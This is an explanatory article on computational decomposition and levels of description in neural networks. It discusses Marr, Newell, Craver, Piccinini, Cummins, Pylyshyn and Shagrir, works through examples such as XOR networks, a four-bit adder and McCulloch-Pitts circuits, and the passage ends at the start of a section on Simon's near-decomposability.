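# Computational decomposition and levels of description in neural networks

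## What are computational steps and levels of description?

An artificial neural network is a system of simple, connected processing units that turns one list of numbers into another. People usually describe these networks by their tasks, such as translating text, classifying images or writing computer programs, but an engineer can also describe the same network as a long series of multiplications and additions. Each of these is a level of description. Computational decomposition means breaking a computation into simpler computations that combine to produce the whole, as long multiplication breaks into single-digit products, shifts and additions. It ends at primitive operations, which contain no simpler computations. For neural networks, the interesting question is whether there are meaningful intermediate steps between the arithmetic and the task, such as "compare these two items, then compare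 the results".

### Units, weights and the forward pass

Each unit in a network has a number called its activation, and each connection between two units has a number called its weight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the usual rule for calculating one unit's influence on another, which is to multiply the sending unit's activation by the connection's weight. For example, a unit with activation 1 contributes 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and applies an activation function to the sum to get its own activation. A step function with a threshold of 0.65 turns a sum of 0.7 into 1 and a sum of 0.2 into 0. A sigmoid function, whose graph is S-shaped, turns 0.7 into about 0.9, and its output changes gradually with the sum. Many networks also add a constant, called the bias, to a unit's sum.

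Units are usually arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. In the encyclopedia's example, each of 100 input units for features such as "has hooves" connects to each of 100 output units for animals such as "horse", so one forward pass uses 10,000 weights. A learning rule sets those weights, so nobody writes down the steps that the trained network will follow. Over many rounds, the rule compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts each weight slightly.

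A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate list of activations for each word or word fragment in a text and passes all the lists through the same layers. Its layers also contain an attention operation, which computes from the text how much each position uses information from the others. In a simple layered network, the trained weights alone determine how information mixes.

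### Functions and algorithms

A function pairs inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a procedure for getting from the input to the output, and one function can have many algorithms. The philosopher John Morrison (2024) illustrates this in *Algorithms for Neural Networks* with a network that learns to map 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might compute 2x+2 by doubling the input and then adding two, or 2(x+1) by adding one and then doubling. Given the input 3, the first procedure produces the intermediate value 6 and the second produces 4, but both output 8. The procedures differ only in this intermediate value, and because the two formulas are equal for every x, no test of outputs can distinguish them. The network might also have memorised four separate answers. Testing it on new inputs could reveal this, because a list of four answers has no entry for 5.

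The logical function "exclusive or" (XOR) is an example small enough to inspect completely. It takes two statements, p and q, and is true when exactly one of them is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a network with only an input and an output layer cannot compute XOR, whatever its weights, but a network with a hidden layer can. Suppose that each unit turns on (activation 1) when its summed input exceeds its threshold and otherwise stays off (activation 0).

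In network A, both hidden units receive p and q with weights of 1. The first has a threshold of 0.5, so it comes on when at least one input is on. The second has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives the first hidden unit with weight 1 and the second with weight −1. In network B, one hidden unit receives p with weight 1 and q with weight −1, and the other receives p with weight −1 and q with weight 1. Each has a threshold of 0.5, and the output unit comes on when either hidden unit is on.

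| p | q | A: at least one | A: both | B: p only | B: q only | Output of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The networks have the same number of units and the same outputs, but their hidden layers show that network A checks for "at least one, but not both", while network B checks for "p alone, or q alone".

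### Marr's three levels

The most widely used scheme for separating levels of description comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who worked on vision. Using a supermarket cash register as his example, Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing device requires answering questions at three levels: what the device computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and how hardware physically implements them.

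At the top level, which Marr called computational theory, the cash register does addition because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These rules do not define addition uniquely, although Marr thought they did, because taking the cube root of the sum of two cubes also obeys all four. They still show how a task can constrain a computation before anyone considers the mechanism.

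The middle level is representation and algorithm. A cash register might use decimal numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. Marr stressed that the choice of representation affects which operations are easy. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary; decimal makes it easy to spot a power of ten and hard to spot a power of two, and binary does the reverse. The bottom level is hardware. A child with a pencil may carry out the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a computer that runs a standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe and is built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

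Marr's "computational" level describes the task a system performs, while the steps of the computation belong to his algorithmic level. A proposed computational decomposition of a network is therefore a claim at the algorithmic level, despite the word "computational". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, renames Marr's computational level "behavioural" to avoid this confusion.

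Several groups have applied the scheme to neural networks. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one finding about grammar at three levels. At the computational level, a model can complete sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, it locates the subject, then identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, then picks the matching verb. At the implementation level, a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number. Evidence for the computational description is not by itself evidence for the other two.

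Analyzing the task alone can still produce substantial predictions. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes work that started from the fact that language models are trained to predict the next piece of text. The researchers inferred that these models should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. When OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if it was 29. This result shows the influence of the training objective, but not what procedure GPT-4 used to count.

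Ku and colleagues also warn that the distinction between algorithm and implementation is less clear in neural networks. A programmer can read the text of a conventional program separately from the machine that runs it. In a trained network, the weights implement the procedure and are also the only record of it.

### Newell's symbol level

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, used "level" in a more demanding way. Computer engineers describe a machine as a stack of systems: devices, electrical circuits, logic circuits, registers that hold strings of bits, and above these the program, or symbol level. Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, specified each by a medium, components that process the medium, laws for assembling the components, and laws that determine the behaviour of the assembled system. At the register level the medium is strings of bits and the components are registers and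 functional units. At the symbol level the medium is symbols and the expressions built from them, the components are memories and operations, and the machine interprets expressions in sequence. (Newell's address proposed a further level above this one, at which an observer describes an agent only by its knowledge and goals.)

Not everything has a symbol-level description. Any object can be described by its mass alone, ignoring its colour and shape, but Newell pointed out that not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit. Most tangles of wire do not compute any logical operation, so a description in terms of "and" and "or" would be false of them. Each higher level in his stack applies only to a special class of the systems below it, and only approximately, because faults at a lower level can produce behaviour that the higher level cannot explain.

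The XOR networks can be described at the logic level, but they have no symbol level in Newell's sense because they contain no memory that holds expressions and nothing that interprets expressions one after another. Whether a large trained network has a symbol level is an empirical question about that network.

### Levels of composition

In biology and neuroscience, "level" can also refer to composition, with cells at a lower level than the organs they make up. The philosopher of science Carl Craver argues in *Levels* (2015) that much confusion comes from treating these levels as the same as Marr's. Marr's levels are different descriptions of the same whole system, so an algorithm is not inside the task it performs. Levels of composition relate a whole to its parts. For example, the hippocampus, a brain region that helps a rat learn a maze, is part of the rat's spatial memory system. The hippocampus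 contains connections between cells, and changes at these connections contribute to what it does. The connections contain certain receptor molecules, which contribute to those changes.

Network A illustrates the difference. Its "both" unit and the connections from p and q form a small network for "and" within the larger one. This part is one level down in composition, but all three of Marr's questions apply to it as well: it computes "and", it does so by adding two numbers and comparing the sum with 1.5, and some physical machine carries this out. The procedure "at least one, but not both" belongs to the whole of network A, so it has no separate location alongside the units.

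A network's layers are ordered by the flow of information, and Craver calls this kind of ordering "levels of processing". The hidden layer of network A comes before the output unit, but it is neither a part nor a description of that unit. When researchers speak of a network's "higher" layers, they normally mean later ones, which do not describe the network any more abstractly than early ones do.

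Craver also requires that a component of a mechanism contribute to the activity under study. Someone could divide a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections, but these pieces do not explain how the dog does anything. The same system can therefore have different components for different activities. Some philosophers would drop the word "level" entirely. *Levels of Organization* argues that even Craver's modest account has problems, and that the simpler notions of scale and composition can explain everything it explains. This dispute matters little for neural networks, because both sides keep the relation between part and whole.

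### Symbols in the minimal sense

In its minimal sense, a symbol is a discrete token that a system processes according to its type. The word "banana" contains three tokens of the type "a", and a spelling checker treats all three alike. In the XOR networks, activations of 1 and 0 are tokens of two different types. Small disturbances to these values do not change the result. If the inputs to the "both" unit were 0.9 and 0.8, they would sum to 1.7, and the unit would come on exactly as it does for 1 and 1.

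Sigmoid units lack this sharpness, because every small change in their input changes their output. Whether their activations fall into a few types is therefore a matter of degree. Most modern networks use graded activations, so they don't automatically satisfy even the minimal definition.

The definition is deliberately minimal. Marr's symbols stand for things, and Newell's also combine into expressions, but a token can meet this definition without doing either. The structured symbols of classical theories of mind must meet much stronger requirements. It also matters which of Marr's levels the word "symbolic" describes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks weaken the case for symbolic accounts of human thought at the algorithmic level, because they now show behaviour that once seemed to require symbols. But it maintains that symbolic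 explanations can remain useful at the computational level, as descriptions of the problem a mind or network solves.

### Arithmetic steps and meaningful steps

Every neural network has sub-steps. Morrison's example network has one input unit, hidden layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output unit, with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Each forward pass therefore uses 80 weights in 80 multiplications, along with the sums and activation functions of 21 units. A list of these operations would be a complete and exact account of how the network reaches its answer. The formula for that answer, 2x+2, has only one multiplication and one addition. The list alone does not show whether the network computes 2x on the way, or x+1, or neither. One unit might carry the value x+1, or the value might be spread over all eight units of a layer. The 80 products might also combine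 to give the right answer for each input without either quantity playing a part at any stage.

The question is therefore whether a network has sub-steps that make sense as parts of the task. The hidden units of network A compute such sub-steps. One represents "at least one input is on", which is a statement about p and q, and reversing its activation can change the answer. Each product in the animal network also has a meaning, such as how much "has hooves" counts in favour of "horse", because a modeller labelled the units at both ends of the connection. Hidden units in a trained network have no such labels. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that when a network has billions of parameters, it is hard to tell what individual parameters are for, and equally hard to identify the procedure behind a decision.

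A neural network may not carry out a meaningful procedure at all, so its size may not be the only obstacle to finding one. Newell's remark about circuits also applies to networks, since a system can have a complete description at one level and none at the next. Morrison counts Patricia and Paul Churchland among the philosophers who deny that algorithms are the way to understand neural networks. He disagrees with them, but he also rejects the standard view that a network implements an algorithm only if it has parts corresponding to the algorithm's steps.

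## When is an operation computationally primitive?

Most adults know single-digit products by heart. Someone who remembers that 6 × 7 is 42 does no smaller sums to get the answer, although recalling it still involves a lot of brain activity. Someone who has forgotten may add 7 to 35, so the same product is a primitive operation for one person and a short computation for another. Any claim about the computational steps inside a person, a chip or a neural network therefore depends on which operations are primitive for that system. Philosophers have proposed several ways of identifying primitive operations, which do not always give the same results.

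### Mechanistic and computational explanation

A mechanistic explanation explains what a system can do by describing its parts, their functions and their organisation. Biologists explain circulation this way, by describing a heart that pumps blood, vessels that carry it and valves that keep it moving in one direction. In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) applied this approach to computers. A computer has processors, memory units, and input and output devices. These contain registers and circuits, which contain logic gates, small devices that follow rules such as "return 1 if both inputs are 1". At every stage down to the gates, the parts perform simpler computations than the whole, so the mechanistic explanation is also computational.

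The mechanistic explanation can go further than logic gates, because the electrical behavior of a gate's transistors and wires explains its outputs. But these parts do not perform simpler computations, so Piccinini calls logic gates primitive computing components. Other parts of a computer, such as the battery and the fan, are not part of the computational explanation, even though the computer would soon stop without them.

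Piccinini uses "function" to mean what a part is for. A heart makes noise as well as pumping, but its function is to pump, and a heart that fails to pump is defective. Likewise, a gate that returns 0 when it should return 1 has miscomputed. None of this requires meaning, so on his account an adding circuit processes numerals whether or not they stand for numbers to anyone.

### Digits and strings

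Gates process digits, which are symbols in the minimal sense. Piccinini specifies that digits are physical states or components and come in a finite number of types. In an ordinary computer, a digit is a voltage. Suppose that voltages near 0 count as the digit 0, voltages near 5 count as the digit 1, and a voltage of 2.5 is not a digit. A NOT gate, which reverses its input, might receive 0.1 volts at one time and 0.3 volts at another. Both inputs are 0s, so both outputs must be close enough to 5 volts for the next gate to respond to them in the same way.

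Different types of input must also be able to produce different outputs, though they need not always do so. An AND gate, for example, returns 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 for the other three combinations.

Timing also matters. A memory cell that switches from 0 to 1 passes through 2.5 volts on the way. This causes no trouble in a well-designed machine, because nothing else responds to the cell until its voltage has settled. Piccinini regards this synchronisation as part of what makes a voltage a digit.

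A string is an ordered series of digits. The order can come from the digits' positions along a tape or from the times at which they arrive. A computer can also scatter a long string across its memory and keep a list of addresses that records the order. Piccinini defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings, and possibly its internal states, by a general rule. The rule must apply to all the relevant strings, and its result must depend on which digits they contain and in what order.

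This definition excludes some systems that nearly meet it. A stomach takes in food and transforms it, but it mixes everything together, and the order of the bites makes little difference. A truly random number generator produces strings of digits, but no rule determines which digit comes next. Some automatic looms follow a program, but they make the same motions whatever thread they receive.

### A four-bit adder

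Piccinini illustrates complex components with a circuit that adds two strings of four binary digits, or bits. It works like column addition on paper. The circuit adds the rightmost pair of bits, passes any carry to the next pair, and continues to the left. In binary, 1 + 1 is 10, so a column that adds two 1s leaves a 0 and carries a 1. Here is the sum of 0111 (seven) and 0110 (six):

| Column | Bit from 0111 | Bit from 0110 | Carry in | Sum bit | Carry out |
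|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Twos | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eights | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sum bits, read from the bottom row to the top, are 1101, which is thirteen. The result depends on each carry arriving in time. If the carry from the twos column reached the fours column too late, the fours column would add only 1 + 1 and output 0. The circuit's result would then be 1001, which is nine.

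Each column is itself a small circuit, commonly built from five gates. In the fours column, an XOR ("exactly one") gate receives the two input bits and returns 0. A second XOR gate combines this 0 with the incoming carry of 1 and returns 1, which is the sum bit. The other three gates compute the outgoing carry. An AND gate receives the two input bits and returns 1, a second AND gate receives the incoming carry and the 0 from the first XOR gate and returns 0, and an OR gate combines these two results and returns 1. The ones column never receives a carry and needs only an XOR gate and an AND gate, so the whole adder has 17 gates.

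The level below gates is easiest to see in a NOT gate. In most current chips, a NOT gate consists of two transistors, which act as electrical switches. One connects the output wire to the power supply and the other connects it to ground. A high input voltage closes the switch to ground and opens the switch to the supply, so the output voltage falls. This explanation of how the gate turns a 1 into a 0 involves no simpler operation on digits. A single transistor does not return a digit by itself, because when it is open it leaves the output wire connected to nothing.

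Some textbook logic gates perform operations that can be broken into simpler computations. Piccinini writes that the operations of logic gates are too trivial to analyse this way, but whether that is true of a particular gate depends on how engineers built it. Logic alone cannot settle the question, because a logician can define AND using NAND ("not both") and NOT, or define NAND using AND and NOT. The usual AND gate on a chip is a NAND gate followed by a NOT gate, with a wire between them that carries a digit. By Piccinini's standard, that AND gate performs a two-step computation, while the NAND gate is primitive.

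Primitives can also be much larger than gates. Piccinini notes that some computing mechanisms, such as old mechanical calculators, contain no logic gates, and that their simplest computing components may process whole strings of digits. For example, one turn of a crank might move a set of linked gears and add an entire number to the total, with no part whose function is to add a single column. Addition would be primitive in that calculator, although the chip uses 17 gates to add four bits. Whether addition is primitive therefore depends on how a particular machine carries it out.

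### Functional analysis

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) had earlier described a more general kind of decomposition, which applies to factories and organs as well as computers. Some capacities fall directly under a law of nature. For example, an object released under water rises if the upward force of the water is greater than the object's weight, as Archimedes' principle predicts. Other capacities need to be analysed into simpler capacities, organised in a way that a flow chart could describe. An assembly line can make a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in the right order. The analysis ends when laws of nature can explain the simplest capacities directly.

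For the adder, Cummins's stopping point is lower than Piccinini's. Cummins counts electronic circuit diagrams as functional analyses, so a diagram that explains a NOT gate by its two transistors should count too. The analysis would end only where semiconductor physics explains a transistor. A gate can therefore be computationally primitive and still have a functional analysis.

Cummins also allowed the simpler capacities to belong to the whole system. A cook who bakes a cake by following a recipe does the stirring and the pouring, and no part of the cook specialises in either. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) quotes a later example from Cummins, multiplying 27 by 32. The calculation includes 2 × 7 = 14 and later, when the person adds 54 to 810, 5 + 1 = 6 in the tens column. A person can do both steps, but as far as anyone knows, people do not have one component for multiplying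 2 by 7 and another for adding 5 and 1.

Piccinini and Craver replied in 2011 that this kind of analysis is an incomplete sketch of a mechanism, and that adding the missing structural details makes it a full explanation. Shagrir raises a difficulty about how those details fit in. A gate is part of an adder, but a voltage is not part of the 0 or 1 it implements, so describing the voltages is a different task from finding smaller parts. Marr's levels and levels of composition differ in the same way, and the two meet at the bottom of the adder.

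For Cummins, an analysis of a capacity explains more when the simpler capacities it uses are much less sophisticated than the original and different in kind from it, so that most of the explanation comes from how they are organised. By this measure, explaining how a machine solves logic problems by its capacity to store 1s and 0s is much better than explaining the overall noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts. Because this is a difference of degree, Cummins offers no sharp line between a real decomposition and a pointless one.

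### Functional architecture and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn (1984), in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, approached the problem from psychology, where a computer program may give the same answers as a person but reach them differently. Such systems are weakly equivalent because they match only in their inputs and outputs. Strongly equivalent systems also carry out the same algorithm. For Pylyshyn, strong equivalence makes sense only relative to a functional architecture, the fixed set of basic operations and resources that a system makes available. An algorithm runs directly on an architecture if each of its elementary steps matches a primitive operation of the architecture.

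Morrison's example is a procedure that doubles its input and then adds two. On a machine that has both operations as primitives, it takes two steps for any input. A machine that can only add one would have to imitate them by repeating that operation. Not counting the steps that keep track of the repetitions, the input 3 would take five steps (three to reach 6 and two more to reach 8), and the input 100 would take 102. Both machines give the same answers, but only the first runs the procedure directly, while the second emulates an architecture that it does not have.

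Pylyshyn's example is looking up an entry in a table. A computer that can fetch a stored item by its address takes roughly the same number of steps however long the table is. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores everything on one long tape and moves along it one cell at a time, can imitate each fetch, but the number of steps it takes grows with the square of the number of entries.

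Pylyshyn used this difference to build a test he called complexity equivalence. A series of operations without branches or loops can collapse into one larger primitive as long as each operation takes a fixed time, but a loop that repeats more often for longer inputs cannot. An operation is therefore not primitive if the time or memory it uses varies with its input. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence.

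The four-bit adder passes the test for a primitive operation. It has four columns whatever the bits are, and a synchronised machine allows the same time for every sum. A programmer who uses a processor's "add" instruction treats addition as a single step, and no other instruction can use the intermediate carries. In Piccinini's terms, though, the same circuit contains 17 simpler computations. The two answers are compatible because the first concerns the operations available to a program and the second concerns the computations inside the hardware.

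Nobody can look up the human mind's instruction set, so Pylyshyn relied on behavioural evidence. People who think aloud while solving a problem sometimes report intermediate states. Reaction times can indicate whether a task takes more processing as the input changes. Researchers found that they could systematically explain children's subtraction errors, which can look like random carelessness, by assuming many very detailed rules and sub-steps.

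Pylyshyn also required the mind's primitives to be cognitively impenetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals cannot change how they work. *Re: Pylyshyn on Cognitive Architecture*, a discussion page from the University of Southampton, illustrates impenetrability with the moon illusion. The moon looks bigger near the horizon than high in the sky, even to people who know that its size has not changed.

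This evidence is stronger for ruling out primitives than for confirming them. Finding an intermediate state shows that an operation has further steps, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody has thought of the right experiment. Pylyshyn accepted this, and also that the complexity and impenetrability criteria might identify different sets of operations.

### Is primitiveness relative to a vocabulary?

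Pylyshyn called primitiveness "a theory-relative notion" and gave no necessary and sufficient conditions for it. Cummins treated a part's function as relative to the explanation that appeals to it. Piccinini, by contrast, argued that what a mechanism computes is a matter of fact. In his view, scientists may choose whether to explain how a heart pumps or why it makes a noise, but the correct explanation of either does not depend on them.

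Relabeling the voltages in a circuit does not change where its decomposition stops, because the number of gates and the connections between them stay the same. For example, an AND gate outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. If an engineer labels high voltages 0 and low voltages 1, the same gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, which is the rule for OR. Piccinini treats such descriptions as different notations for the same computation.

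Whether addition is primitive depends on whether the question is about a program's operations or a circuit's computations. Primitiveness is relative to a vocabulary in this limited way, but once the question is about a circuit, the answer depends on how the circuit is built, not on the analyst's preference. In a binary adder, a wire takes the carry from the twos column to the fours column, and an engineer who holds it at 0 changes the answer to 7 + 6 from 13 to 9. The imagined crank calculator has no corresponding intermediate state to change.

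This reasoning is harder to apply when nobody knows which physical states count as digits. Piccinini leaves it to the relevant scientists to identify a system's parts and their functions. This works well for chips, because engineers designed them and have the diagrams, but brains and trained neural networks come with no such diagrams of their intermediate steps. Shagrir argues that some physical systems implement more than one automaton (an abstract machine with states and rules for moving between them) at the same time. If so, a system's physical organisation may not determine which computation it performs, even without the far stronger claim that every system computes everything.

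### Must computation use digits?

Analog computers process continuous quantities, such as voltages that can take any value within a range. They do not sort these quantities into a finite number of types, so they do not compute under the 2007 account. Piccinini accepted this result. He noted that such machines used to be called "differential analyzers", and thought they came to share the name "computer" with digital machines partly by historical accident. Analog computers could have their own mechanistic explanation.

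Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, regards analog computation as genuine computation. Long before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title, and the people who held the job used slide rules as well as written digits. A slide rule represents numbers by lengths. To multiply 2 by 3, the user places a length proportional to the logarithm of 2 end to end with one proportional to the logarithm of 3, and reads 6 at the end. (Shagrir, who also accepts analog computation, disagrees about this example and classes slide rules as lookup tables.)

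Maley compares two ways of storing the number 86. A digital computer can hold it as 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. An analog computer can hold it as 86 volts in a single circuit element. In both cases, the voltages represent the number, and a computation changes them. Warming the circuit with a hair dryer or painting it red would not count as computation. For Maley, a device computes when it manipulates representations, whether digits or magnitudes, through a mechanism that responds only to the properties that do the representing.

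Excluding analog computers was reasonable given Piccinini's original aim of fitting the practice of computer scientists and computability theorists, whose computations operate on strings. The exclusion is harder to defend in an account of everything that computes, and Piccinini later changed his view. Shagrir explains that Piccinini's book *Physical Computation* (2015) keeps strings of digits only in its definition of digital computation. Its broader notion of generic computation covers any mechanism with the function of manipulating "vehicles" (variables or their values) by a rule that depends only on differences between portions of the vehicles. The physical material is irrelevant, so voltages and water levels could both serve as vehicles. Analog computers therefore count as computing, while cooking and digestion still do not, because they depend on what their ingredients are made of.

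The broader definition also allows for primitives that don't operate on digits. Many analog computers contain integrators, which add up a changing quantity over time. An integrator can be primitive if it contains no simpler rule-governed operation.

### One step or two

Shagrir thinks that defining computation by digits is only one example of a wider mistake, which is to define it by any particular kind of internal structure. His main illustration is a device that Itamar Pitowsky proposed for averaging three numbers, an insulated box with three equal compartments separated by removable walls. If the compartments start at 10, 20 and 60 degrees, removing both walls at once brings the whole box to 30 degrees, the average. Removing only the wall between the first two compartments brings those two to 15 degrees, and removing the other wall then brings the whole box to two thirds of 15 plus one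 third of 60, which is again 30.

Removing the walls one at a time produces an intermediate result, 15, and breaks the averaging into two simpler operations, while removing them together averages in a single step. Cummins proposed in 1989 that a system computes a function only if it proceeds through steps, as a program does. Shagrir argues that the box creates a dilemma for this view. If a single step is not enough, then the box computes when the walls are removed one at a time but not when they are removed together, which seems absurd. If a single step is enough, then nearly every physical process qualifies, and the requirement no longer distinguishes computing from other processes.

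Shagrir argues instead that a system computes when it implements some formal structure, its states represent things, and the relation between its inputs and outputs mirrors a relation among the things represented. The box computes an average when its temperatures stand for three numbers, such as exam marks. Boiling water obeys similar physical laws, but its temperatures normally stand for nothing. Steps and digits still matter on this view because they distinguish kinds of computation.

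Piccinini uses function to decide whether a system computes, while Shagrir uses representation. Their accounts usually agree about calculators, since the people who build calculators give them both a purpose and something to represent. They disagree about a machine that sorts meaningless strings into alphabetical order. Piccinini holds that it can compute correctly whether or not it represents anything, while Shagrir and Maley require representation. But neither side requires a computation to contain simpler computations. Piccinini holds that a NAND gate computes in a single step, and he also counts typical neural networks as computationally primitive. For Shagrir, the box can compute an average even when both walls are removed at the same time.

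## Can a network compute something without computing it in steps?

According to Piccinini, a digital computer is a kind of neural network. In *There Are Many Kinds of Computing Systems* (2015), he describes neural networks as sets of connected computing units, and a chip made of logic gates fits that description. The chip's computation can be broken down into the computations of its gates, but some other networks may compute as a whole even though none of their parts does.

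In *Some Neural Networks Compute, Others Don't*, Piccinini (2008) argued that many neural networks compute, some classically, including ordinary digital computers, and others non-classically. He also argued that some networks do not compute at all, and that brains may well be among them.

He was using "compute" in the digital sense of computability theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can calculate. A network that turns one continuously varying signal into another does not compute in that sense, but it can under his later, generic definition. Piccinini and Scarantino apply the generic definition to brains in *Computation vs. Information Processing*. Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses, and this signaling seems to depend mainly on how often the pulses come, not on their physical makeup. If so, brains compute in the generic sense, whether or not they also compute digitally.

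Piccinini and Scarantino describe classical computation as, roughly, digital computation that follows a fixed algorithm step by step. Digital computation in general requires only a rule that relates output strings to input strings. A system can obey the rule for XOR, for example, without following any particular procedure. They include standard backpropagation networks in this wider class. (Backpropagation is the usual method of training, which works backwards from errors in the output to find how to adjust each weight.)

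### Programs and steps

Many philosophers have held that computing means executing a program. In *Connectionist Computation* (2007), Piccinini pointed out that this view conflicts with two others that are hard to give up, namely that typical neural networks compute and that they do not execute programs. According to Piccinini, Martin Roth tried to resolve the conflict in 2005 by arguing that such networks do execute programs. Piccinini instead denied that all computing is program execution.

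In *Computations and Computers in the Sciences of Mind and Brain*, Piccinini (2003) explained that when a computer executes a program, one part of it, the program, causes another part, the processor, to perform operations on the data. Ordinary neural networks do not execute instructions in this way. Piccinini thought a neuron was better compared to a logic gate than to a "processor", as some researchers call it, because a neuron either fires or does not, and follows no instructions.

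A system without a program can still have steps. The four-bit adder executes no program, but each of its 17 gates computes. In 2003, Piccinini wrote only that the processes of many connectionist systems (neural networks used as models of the mind) do not divide "in any obvious way" into the steps of a program. This leaves open whether they divide in a less obvious way.

### Networks of logic gates

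The clearest examples of neural networks that compute in steps are among the oldest. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that either fire or stay silent at each moment. This all-or-none behaviour let them describe what each neuron does in logical terms.

*The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004) traces the idea to the 1920s, when Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, imagined "psychons", the simplest possible mental events. Each psychon either happened or did not, and stood for a proposition about its cause. In 1929 McCulloch realized that the pulses of neurons might be these events. He could not work out how to treat closed loops, in which activity seemed to be one of its own causes, until he met the logician Walter Pitts.

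One of their networks models an illusion of temperature. A cold object that touches the skin very briefly can feel hot, while one that stays there feels cold. The network has receptors for heat and cold, two units for the sensations of heat and cold, and two units in between. One of these, a relay, fires one moment after the cold receptor does. The other fires if, one moment earlier, the relay fired and the cold receptor did not, which means that the cold has just stopped. The heat sensation follows one moment after either this unit or the heat receptor fires. The cold sensation follows one moment after the relay and the cold receptor fire together. A touch of cold that lasts for one moment has these effects:

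| Moment | Cold receptor | Relay | "Cold has just stopped" | Heat sensation | Cold sensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the cold continues, the relay and the receptor both fire at moment 2, and the cold sensation begins at moment 3. Each unit performs a simple logical operation on digits, and together these operations explain the network's response. The network therefore has a computational decomposition in Piccinini's sense, with single units as its primitives.

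Because of the resemblance to computer circuits, the mathematician John von Neumann could use McCulloch and Pitts's notation for digital circuits in his 1945 design for an electronic computer, as *Alan Turing and Neural Computation* recounts. The theory was less successful as an account of the brain. Piccinini notes that it depended on heavily simplifying real neurons and on assuming that a single pulse has a proposition as its content. He adds that, contrary to a common belief, McCulloch and Pitts did not prove their networks equal in power to Turing machines, and recognised that the networks were less powerful.

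### Graded values between digital inputs and outputs

The units of most trained networks do not act as logic gates, because their activations can take any value in a range. Network C, a variation on the XOR networks, shows the difference this makes. Its two hidden units have sigmoid activation functions, and each receives p and q with weights of 1. The first has a bias of 0.5 and the second a bias of −3. The output unit multiplies the first activation by 0.75, subtracts the second, and turns on if the result exceeds 0.45.

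| Number of inputs on | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Result at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0 |

Network C computes XOR, and its inputs and outputs are digits. But rounding its hidden activations to 0 or 1 would destroy the information they carry, because the first hidden unit's activation would always round to 1 and the second's to 0. No single unit turns digits into digits, since the hidden units turn digits into graded values and the output unit turns those values back into a digit.

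If computing requires digits, no part of network C computes, so the network as a whole is primitive in Piccinini's sense. The same reasoning would explain why he counts typical neural networks as primitive, and why McCulloch and Pitts's networks are not. But network C has only four possible inputs, so each hidden unit has only three possible activations, and someone could count these as three types of digit. That objection is less convincing for a network with thousands of inputs, whose activations may take an enormous number of closely spaced values that nothing in the network sorts into types.

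Even if network C is primitive in this sense, its two hidden activations are meaningful. Both rise with the number of inputs that are on, and the output unit combines them so that its output is highest when exactly one input is on. A reasonable description of the procedure is "count the inputs that are on, then check whether the count is one". Under the broader 2015 definition of computation, these operations can count as computations. The digit-based test therefore cannot show that a network lacks meaningful intermediate steps.

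A laptop running network C stores 0.62 as a string of bits and multiplies it using logic gates, so that process certainly breaks into simpler digital computations. *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* treats such programs as brute-force simulations of processes that are "not fundamentally algorithmic". This distinction between a process and its simulation makes good sense for a brain, which exists apart from any simulation of it, but is less clear for a language model, which normally exists only as a program running on chips. Even if the gates count as part of the model, they explain only how it multiplies and adds, not whether those operations amount to steps of the task.

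### Systems whose parts interact strongly

A network may also lack separate steps because its parts affect one another so much that none has a job of its own. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, gave the classic account of when a complex system has separable parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside each part.

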